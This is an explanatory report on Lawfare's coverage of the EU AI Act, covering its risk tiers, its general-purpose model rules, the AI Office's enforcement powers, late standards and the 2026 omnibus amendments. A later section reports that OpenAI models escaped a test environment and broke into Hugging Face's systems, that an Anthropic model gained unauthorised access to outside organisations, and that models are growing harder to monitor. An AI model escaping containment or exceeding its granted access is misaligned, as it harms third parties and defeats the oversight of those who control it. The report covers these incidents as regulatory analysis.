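# Lawfare's Coverage of the EU AI Act and International AI Governance

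## What Lawfare is and the European law its writers discuss

Lawfare is a non-profit American publication on law and national security. Its articles, podcasts and collected government documents are free, and its motto is "Hard National Security Choices". Since at least January 2023 its contributors have written about the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets companies' duties according to the risk their AI poses. They have also followed governments' wider efforts to agree on rules for AI. The views in each article are its writers' own, and contributors often disagree with one another.

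### The publication

Benjamin Wittes and two law professors, Robert Chesney and Jack Goldsmith, started Lawfare on 1 September 2010. Wittes (2025), in *The Situation*, recalled that they intended it as a blog for the three of them on questions of counterterrorism law that few other people followed. It took up technology policy later, as counterterrorism became less dominant in American security policy. By its fifteenth anniversary, the site had more than 20 people at its Monday editorial meeting and produced a daily podcast and two other regular ones. According to Wittes, Lawfare does not rely on website advertising, and reader support makes up a growing share of its budget.

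Lawfare's publisher is the Lawfare Institute, a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, according to Lawfare's donation page. Its tie to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is less clear. Lawfare's review of the year 2025 carried the line "Published by The Lawfare Institute in Cooperation With Brookings", as did a Lawfare article page in May 2026. However, the site's footer in 2026 names only the institute, and Lawfare's description of itself doesn't mention Brookings. This is not enough to conclude that the cooperation has ended. In July 2026, Lawfare listed Wittes, its editor in chief, as a senior fellow at Brookings and Scott Anderson, its general counsel, as a fellow there.

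Current and former officials, practising lawyers, academics and other experts outside the staff write many of Lawfare's articles. Under its *Editorial Guidelines*, an article should normally be 1,500 to 3,000 words long, focus on legal or policy analysis and treat opposing views fairly. Lawfare almost never publishes op-eds. Its intended readers are policymakers, practitioners and anyone patient enough to follow a complicated issue. Authors can still reach firm conclusions, and several who write on the AI Act do.

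Scaling Laws is Lawfare's podcast on AI. Its hosts are Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas School of Law, and Alan Rozenshtein, an associate professor at the University of Minnesota Law School and Lawfare's research director. The first episode on Lawfare's list covers the defeat of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in the US Congress. Most of the early episodes cover American matters such as the White House's AI Action Plan, chip export controls and state bills. One of the first eighteen mentions Europe in its title, "Contrasting and Conflicting Efforts to Regulate Big Tech: EU v. U.S." Lawfare's daily podcast also covers AI. In an episode released on 13 November 2026, Peter Harrell and Aya Ibrahim discussed AI regulation and US–China policy on the next Congress's agenda.

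The perspective is therefore largely American, and often Washington's. The contributing editors on Lawfare's *Masthead* work mostly at US universities, think tanks and law firms, though one of them, Kenneth Propp, is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Europe Center. But some of the most detailed articles on the Act argue from European law, citing the EU Court of Justice's rules of interpretation, and discuss the United States only in terms of what its regulators might gain.

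The articles that deal most directly with the Act run from a time when it was still a draft to the first months of its enforcement against model developers:

- **12 January 2023.** Pouget (2023), in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*, doubted that anyone could write the technical standards on which the law relies. Hadrien Pouget was a visiting research analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and had published technical papers on verifying AI systems.
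- **18 May 2026.** Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, examined the powers that the Act's supervisor was about to receive. Joel Christoph is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI.
- **July 2026.** Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, called for better rules on sharing information after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.
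- **16 September 2026.** Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, asked whether the Act covers models that a company uses only in-house.
- **19 October 2026.** Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, asked whether the Act obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

Neither Pouget's nor Christoph's author note discloses a financial stake. The July and October articles also appear on the website of LawAI, which recommends specific amendments to California's law on reporting AI incidents and so has a policy position on the subject they discuss.

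### What the AI Act requires

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains the law to US lawyers as an extension of Europe's product safety regime. Under that regime, a manufacturer has to show that its product meets general safety requirements before selling it. The AI Act applies this method to software and sorts AI systems into risk tiers, mostly by what people use them for.

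Under Article 2, the AI Act covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. The same article exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a good part of Lawfare's usual subject matter falls outside the Act.

The top tier consists of uses that Article 5 bans outright, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils for anything other than medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only under narrow exceptions. Cooper, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *EU AI Act Update* that the 2026 amendments added bans concerning AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented,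 and child sexual abuse material.

High-risk systems are the next tier. They are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness or deciding asylum claims, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under the EU laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk.

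The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or puts its name on it, must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act leaves the definition of "appropriate" to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement.

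Transparency duties apply to some systems whether or not they are high-risk. Under Article 50, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and synthetic text, images, audio and video must carry a mark that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. The Act imposes almost no duties on most other software, such as spam filters.

### General-purpose models and the computing threshold

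General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the kind behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. Bastians and Herbosch write that the law originally targeted only systems with a specific intended purpose, and that legislators added a chapter on models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The law now distinguishes between models and systems, which they call "somewhat artificial". A model is in essence a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is a working application built around a model, such as a chatbot with its interface. Model providers and system providers have different duties and mostly different supervisors.

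Every GPAI provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes with the most capable models and could have a significant impact across the EU. Because there is no agreed measure of capability, Article 51 uses computation instead and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Engineers commonly estimate this figure by multiplying six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and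 17 trillion training tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Article 55 also requires providers in this class to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

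National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises GPAI models. The 2026 amendments widened the office's role, and in the version Christoph describes, it also becomes the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model. Fines for GPAI providers can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore requests for information or refuse access to a model, but under Article 101 the 3 percent ceiling applies to those failings too.

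### When each part applies

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, has moved some of the dates. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. Parliament, Council and Commission reached a political agreement on the AI part on 7 May 2026, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), and Parliament adopted it in June, according to Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The EU's consolidated text of the Act, which Andrš links to, is dated 27 July 2026. Older articles may not reflect these changes. Christoph's, published eleven days after the May agreement, still treats the omnibus as under negotiation.

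| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine GPAI providers; transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of GPAI providers, for models on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III (originally August 2026) |
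| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027); this is the latest date in the Commission's proposal |

The omnibus did not change the start date for GPAI enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents from GPAI providers, access their models to evaluate them and order corrective measures. The rules on the most powerful models are therefore fully enforceable more than a year before companies that sell hiring software must meet the high-risk requirements.

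### The code of practice

The Act tells GPAI providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) gives this gap as the reason for the code of practice, a voluntary document that describes what compliance could look like. The Act called for the code by 2 May 2025, and the Commission published it on 10 July, three weeks before the providers' duties began to apply.

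Independent experts wrote the code of practice, and the AI Office organised the work. One of their four groups covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance for systemic risk. They published successive drafts and revised them after comments from companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for instance, refined the commitments in response to feedback on the second draft. The chairs for the safety and security chapter were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the researcher Matthias Samwald, with six vice chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

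Two of the code's three chapters address all GPAI providers. Under the transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard form about each model, with details such as its design, training data and energy use, and keep it ready for the AI Office. The copyright chapter commits signatories to respect machine-readable signals that website owners use to refuse data collection, take steps against output that infringes copyright, and name a contact for complaints.

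The safety and security chapter is much longer and applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework that sets in advance how much risk it will accept. For each model, it then identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, applies safeguards and sends the AI Office a report. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

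Signing the code is voluntary, and the code is not legally binding even on companies that sign. Bastians and Herbosch still consider the code and the Commission's guidelines on GPAI models the most authoritative interpretation of the Act short of a court ruling. The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will focus on whether they follow the code, while other providers can expect more requests for information, as Christoph notes. Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

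Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and satisfy the AI Office by means of its own choosing.

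## Can the AI Act's rules be met and enforced?

Pouget argued in a January 2023 Lawfare article that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems rely on technical standards that might be impossible to write. Christoph argued there in May 2026 that the AI Office was about to gain strong powers over the developers of general-purpose models, but that it was unclear whether the office would use them.

### The argument that the standards may be impossible

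Pouget noted that the drafts of the Act called for "suitable" risk management and "appropriate" metrics but left the tests, pass marks and development methods to harmonised standards, as is normal in EU product law. A company may ignore a standard, but must then typically prove that its own solution protects consumers at least as well. In practice, the people who write the standards decide how much innovation to give up for safety. Pouget thought they had unusually little room for compromise, because the United States and China seemed willing to let developers go ahead before workable standards existed.

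His next premise is that, as of early 2023, engineers did not know how to make the most advanced AI systems respect people's safety and rights reliably, or even how to test whether they did. These systems are neural networks, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An image classifier can learn to recognise the background of a picture instead of the object in it, or rely on patterns in the pixels that people cannot see. Researchers discovered the pixel problem only when someone thought to test for it, and a standard can list only the tests that someone has thought of. He also noted that users got ChatGPT to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, although OpenAI had worked to prevent that.

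The Act also relies on transparency and human oversight, so that people can understand a system and overrule it even if engineers cannot guarantee that it will behave well. Pouget doubted that this would work either. He quoted the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who had dismissed most explainable AI as "nonsense", and cited a 2020 study showing that two popular explanation tools could make untrustworthy models seem reliable. He also argued that AI accidents and biased decisions happened because the precautions needed to prevent them did not exist, not because companies had skipped known ones. If the world's leading engineers had not found such precautions, he thought, a standards committee probably wouldn't either.

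He limited this claim to neural networks in high-risk uses. For narrow, low-risk applications, he thought imperfect tools might be enough, and he expected monitoring and record-keeping to help weed out bad systems.

Pouget saw three possible outcomes. The standards bodies might write weak standards that let dangerous systems through, which he thought might be the most likely result if the EU left the work entirely to organisations with large industry interests. They might produce vague standards, or none in time, and leave national authorities and outside assessors to judge products case by case, slowly and inconsistently. Or the EU might set requirements so strict that companies could not use neural networks for many high-risk purposes. Pouget leaned towards this last option, arguing that if a system cannot meet minimum expectations, the system should change rather than the expectations.

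The argument is strongest if a useful standard must include a reliable test of the result. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), a guide that Pouget began and the other two updated in 2025, describes a different kind of standard. In food safety, experts can set a maximum lead content and a laboratory can measure it. According to the guide, similar numerical limits are unlikely for high-risk AI because the field is too diverse and has no long record of products to learn from. A standard could instead specify whose judgement of acceptable risk counts, what expertise the assessors need and which known hazards they must check.

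The final Act leaves room for this approach. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after safeguards be "judged to be acceptable", and under Article 8 that judgement takes account of the state of the art. A system could therefore comply even if nobody can prove that it is safe. Whether this is the kind of weak standard Pouget feared depends on how well expert judgement catches the failures that tests miss, and the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

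### An objection that better tests would not answer

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, raised a more basic problem in *The Developing Law of AI*, an April 2023 paper for Lawfare (Kaminski 2023). She compared the draft Act with Singapore's model framework for AI and a voluntary American one, and found that all three had adopted a light-touch form of risk regulation. Risk regulation tries to reduce harm across society in advance, usually through an expert agency, whereas liability law compensates individuals afterwards.

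She saw good reasons for this choice. AI can harm many people at once, and the cause is often hard to prove in court. Some harms are still only risks, which makes it difficult to sue over them. But she warned that risk regulation brings "policy baggage", meaning problems known from other fields. Such regulation assumes a technology will be used and tries to fix its problems, so lawmakers may not ask whether AI should be used for a given purpose at all. It is also poorly suited to harms to dignity, autonomy and equality, which are hard to measure.

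Better tests could overcome Pouget's objection but not this one. Even a perfect measurement of how accurately a system assesses asylum claims would not settle whether a government should use software for that purpose. This objection applies less to Article 5, which bans certain uses outright. Legislators added to the list of banned uses in 2026.

Kaminski's criticism applies best to the high-risk tier. She argued that regulators relied too much on impact assessments, in which an organisation sets out the harm a system might do and how it will reduce that harm. She wanted them to add elements of precautionary regulation and liability. The Act uses such assessments. In November 2026 the Commission was seeking comments on a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.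 From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk systems must complete the assessment before deployment and send the results to a national authority. The Commission plans to turn the template into an automated online tool, which could make the duty easier to meet, but organisations could also treat the assessment as a form to fill in.

### Late standards and a postponed deadline

In May 2023 the Commission formally asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. According to Pouget and colleagues, press reports in May 2025 suggested that most of the standards would arrive shortly after 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to start, and would only partly cover the legal requirements. *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight* (Bertuzzi,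 2025) described a choice between covering more of the law and avoiding further delay. The digital omnibus then postponed the first high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027.

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to the first harmonised standard under the Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for high-risk systems. The presumption of compliance depends on this publication.

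Pouget was therefore right about timing, and events came closest to his second outcome. He had expected that if the Act took effect before the standards were ready, national authorities would cope as best they could without them. Legislators avoided that by moving the deadline, an option he had not listed.

The delay is much weaker evidence that the standards are impossible to write. According to Pouget and colleagues, European standards organisations have often delivered late, including for medical devices and radio equipment. The process is slow. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft the standards, and the experts must reach consensus before a draft can move on. National standards bodies then comment and vote, and very negative comments can force the experts to rewrite large parts of the draft. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes a committee with hundreds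 of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods, participation and governance. Those problems would have caused delays even if every technical question had an answer.

The October standard does not refute Pouget's argument either. It covers quality management, which is how a company organises and checks its work, and he had already accepted that requirements on documentation and monitoring were feasible. Standards for accuracy and robustness will test his argument better, because he predicted that any set of tests for those qualities would have significant holes.

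His concern about weak standards has not been resolved either. Pouget had expected outside consultants to check whether the standards were specific enough, but the Commission decided to assess them itself. The experts are not allowed to reveal what is in working drafts, and critics say well-resourced technology companies dominate the process. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards organisations work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Outsiders can judge the drafts only once they go out for public comment, as the first ones have.

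### The AI Office's powers

The rules for general-purpose models do not depend on these standards, because the code of practice gives providers one way to comply in the meantime. The AI Office could therefore start enforcing these rules on schedule in August 2026. Christoph describes three powers, each stronger than the last.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider complies, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, can also ask the Commission to request information, but the panel must give reasons.

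Christoph explains that Article 92 allows the office to evaluate a model itself if the information it has received is insufficient or if the Scientific Panel issues an alert about systemic risk. The office can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

When the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk, and in an extreme case to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke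 the law.

The Commission can back up these powers with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for developers with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15 percent of it. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion.

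Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. That figure does not appear in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text as amended. It probably comes from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities or to the bodies that assess products, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

| Annual worldwide turnover | Maximum fine under Article 101 | Maximum if the lower ceiling applied |
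|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €10 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €100 million |

The correction strengthens Christoph's argument that the office has powerful tools. Under the lower ceiling, a provider might have found it cheaper to refuse the request than to reveal a breach. Still, these are maximum amounts. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and give it a hearing. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made under the code of practice, so signing the code could reduce a fine. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

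### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

To predict how the office would behave, Christoph looked at the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they still had an effect, because platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality saw that the Commission was serious. The argument is plausible but unproven, since he gives no example of a platform that changed its conduct for this reason.

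Under the AI Act, as under the DSA, the Commission itself can fine the companies. Christoph contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly. But the team behind the DSA was larger and had experience from competition cases, and the DSA's maximum fine, 6 percent of turnover, is twice as high.

He suggested watching how the office acts after August. It could send questions to every signatory of the code early on or wait for something to go wrong. It could visibly ask more of non-signatories such as Meta, which would give them a reason to sign. It could also use structured dialogue to obtain binding commitments or settle for vague assurances.

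### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

In July 2026, before the office had its powers, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in third-party software and then broke into Hugging Face's live systems, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

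The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler saw the requests as a sign that the office now expected companies to have their documentation ready.

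This is close to the early, broad round of questions that Christoph recommended. But because it followed the July break-in, it doesn't show what the office would have done if nothing had gone wrong.

In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents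 there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code of practice, but the "increased trust" that the Commission promised signatories has not protected them from scrutiny. It's harder to tell whether non-signatories face more scrutiny, because Virkkunen did not say which companies received the August requests.

There is little sign so far that the Commission has used its stronger powers. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they urged the Commission to follow its information requests with the remaining steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. That suggests the Commission had not yet taken any of these steps. However, four months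 is a short time for such a case, and the early DSA proceedings produced no fines within a year.

A legal dispute could also limit what the office can do. The Act exempts research, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the testing of models. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which the OpenAI incident began. Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists AI acting outside human control among the risks that the rules address. But this is the Commission's own reading of the law it enforces, and the Court of Justice may disagree. The exemption may matter less for requests for information than for fines. Both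 companies also have models on the EU market, and the Commission can ask for whatever it needs to assess their compliance.

### Staff and the ability to check

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* before the powers took effect. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan put the unit's staff at 36. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the safety unit is the right starting point, it would have to grow roughly fourfold. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement and signed the November letter, but Christoph independently calls the office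 "significantly underresourced". The omnibus has since made the office responsible for more AI systems.

Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped lead work on the code's safety chapter. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Most members work in academia, though, and they advise the office alongside their other jobs. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and set up a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

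Even with more staff and full access to a model, evaluators would still have to know what to test for, a difficulty Pouget identified in 2023. According to Uuk, the November letter complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

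## Should Europe loosen its AI rules, and will others copy them?

When the Council of the EU approved the AI Act in 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard", as Crum (2025) recalls in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* Two years later, the EU postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect. Lawfare's contributors have discussed whether other countries would follow Europe and whether Europe had regulated too much.

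Lawfare editor Eugenia Lostri discussed American and European approaches to AI regulation with WilmerHale lawyers Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri in *Comparing Approaches to AI Regulation with Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri* (Lostri, Evers and colleagues, 2023). In *Itsiq Benizri on the EU AI Act* (Lostri, Benizri and Patja, 2024), she and Benizri considered whether the Act would become the international model for AI regulation.

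Benizri returned in September 2024, after the resignation of Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had pushed through much of the EU's digital legislation. In *Itsiq Benizri on the Regulatory and Political Implications of Thierry Breton's Resignation* (Frazier, Benizri and Patja, 2024), he told Kevin Frazier that fewer new regulations would be "a good thing". He said lawmakers had thought hard about each law, but perhaps not about how the laws interact. He gave the example of platforms that ask users either to pay or to let the platform use their data for advertising. Data protection authorities and the Commission were both examining this practice under different laws, which left companies unsure what to do.

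Benizri advises companies on EU law, so he sees this confusion firsthand, but mostly from the side of those who must comply. His example predates any enforcement of the AI Act, and it supports removing overlaps between laws more than weakening safeguards. He expected Henna Virkkunen, who was about to take over digital policy, to be less eager to regulate than Breton because she had said Europe needed less regulation. The Commission proposed the digital omnibus 14 months later.

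### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Crum explains that it can happen in two ways. A company that sells in Europe may apply EU rules everywhere because separate versions of its product would cost more (the de facto effect). Other governments may also use EU law as a model for their own (the de jure effect).

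The effect depends on a market too large for companies to abandon, a capable regulator and strict rules. Companies must also be unable to move their business out of the regulator's reach, and must find it hard or expensive to treat European customers differently. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the best-known case. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it influenced laws in California and Brazil.

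In her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, Bradford wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". She thought strict rules might give European companies a commercial advantage if customers prefer AI they can trust. Crum points out that Bradford finished the book before the EU adopted the final Act, and that it never mentions ChatGPT. In *Contrasting and Conflicting Efforts to Regulate Big Tech* (Bradford, Klonick and Frazier, 2025), she, Kate Klonick and Frazier discussed the EU's use of the effect to shape AI.

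Crum doubts that the Act will repeat the GDPR's success. Privacy law built on established policies, whereas nobody is sure what AI's main risks are or which rules will work. The Act also mostly prescribes procedures and leaves much of their content open, so it gives other countries a less complete model to copy. He expects the EU and other governments to try different approaches and learn from one another. But in August 2025, when he was writing, he thought it was too early to measure the Act's influence.

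Companies may apply some parts of the Act worldwide and others only in Europe. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer has good reason to test and document one model for all markets. A company that sells hiring software could more easily add logs and human oversight for European customers alone. Crum cites earlier work by Engler, who also expected companies to vary widely in how well they could separate their European operations. The high-risk tier has no record of compliance to study yet.

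### What the omnibus changed

*The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025) described the Commission's proposal in detail for Lawfare's readers. Mark MacCarthy is a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings. Kenneth Propp of the Atlantic Council once served at the US Mission to the EU and now also advises companies on transatlantic digital policy.

Parliament approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The final text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It differs from the proposal on several points:

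| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Law as adopted, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Duties start six months after standards are available, or on 2 December 2027 if that is earlier | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start 12 months after standards are available, or on 2 August 2028 if that is earlier | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
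| Staff knowledge of AI | The Commission and governments promote it, and companies lose their duty to ensure it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any particular level |
| Systems whose providers claim an exemption from the high-risk tier | No public registration | Registration remains, with less information |
| Use of sensitive data to find and correct bias | Allowed for all AI systems where "necessary" | Allowed for all AI systems where "strictly necessary" |
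| Machine-readable marks on AI output | Deadline moves to 2 February 2027 | Deadline moves to 2 December 2026, only for systems on the market before August 2026 |

MacCarthy and Propp called the proposed changes "minor modifications". The proposal delayed the requirements for high-risk systems but did not rewrite them. It also kept the assessment of effects on fundamental rights and the power of national authorities to act against a system that complied with the Act but posed a significant risk.

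MacCarthy and Propp get some of the law wrong. They list chatbots among the Act's high-risk uses, but a chatbot is high-risk only if it falls under Annex I or Annex III, for example because an employer uses it to screen job applicants. A reader could wrongly conclude from this that the omnibus postponed the rules on general-purpose models, which are the main ones for companies like OpenAI. They also say that providers must carry out the fundamental rights assessment, but that duty falls on certain organisations that use the systems. They put the delay for regulated products at 24 months, but it is 12, because those duties were originally due in August 2027.

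Their word "minor" also understates the effect of a delay under this law. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the European Union's amending regulation, a provider can keep selling new units of an unchanged model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the high-risk requirements for that version. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

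Legislators restored some of the safeguards that the Commission had wanted to drop, as the table shows. They also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. Agence Europe links the ban on "nudification" to a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. Cooper and colleagues note a new fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for companies that withhold necessary information from anyone who turns their systems into high-risk ones.

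In other respects, the final law is looser than the proposal MacCarthy and Propp described. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. For products such as medical devices and toys, the Commission can waive particular AI Act duties where the law covering those products protects people equally well. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure could endanger people or property.

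### Why the EU changed course

MacCarthy and Propp attribute the omnibus to "home-grown fears" that regulation holds back European companies, rather than to pressure from the Trump administration. They cite a report for the EU in which Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, found that Europe had failed to build an innovative technology economy.

Their main evidence is that the omnibus did not touch the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, although these were the laws Washington was most likely to attack. In the same week, the Commission began investigating whether to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. In early December it fined X €120 million and opened competition cases against Meta and Google.

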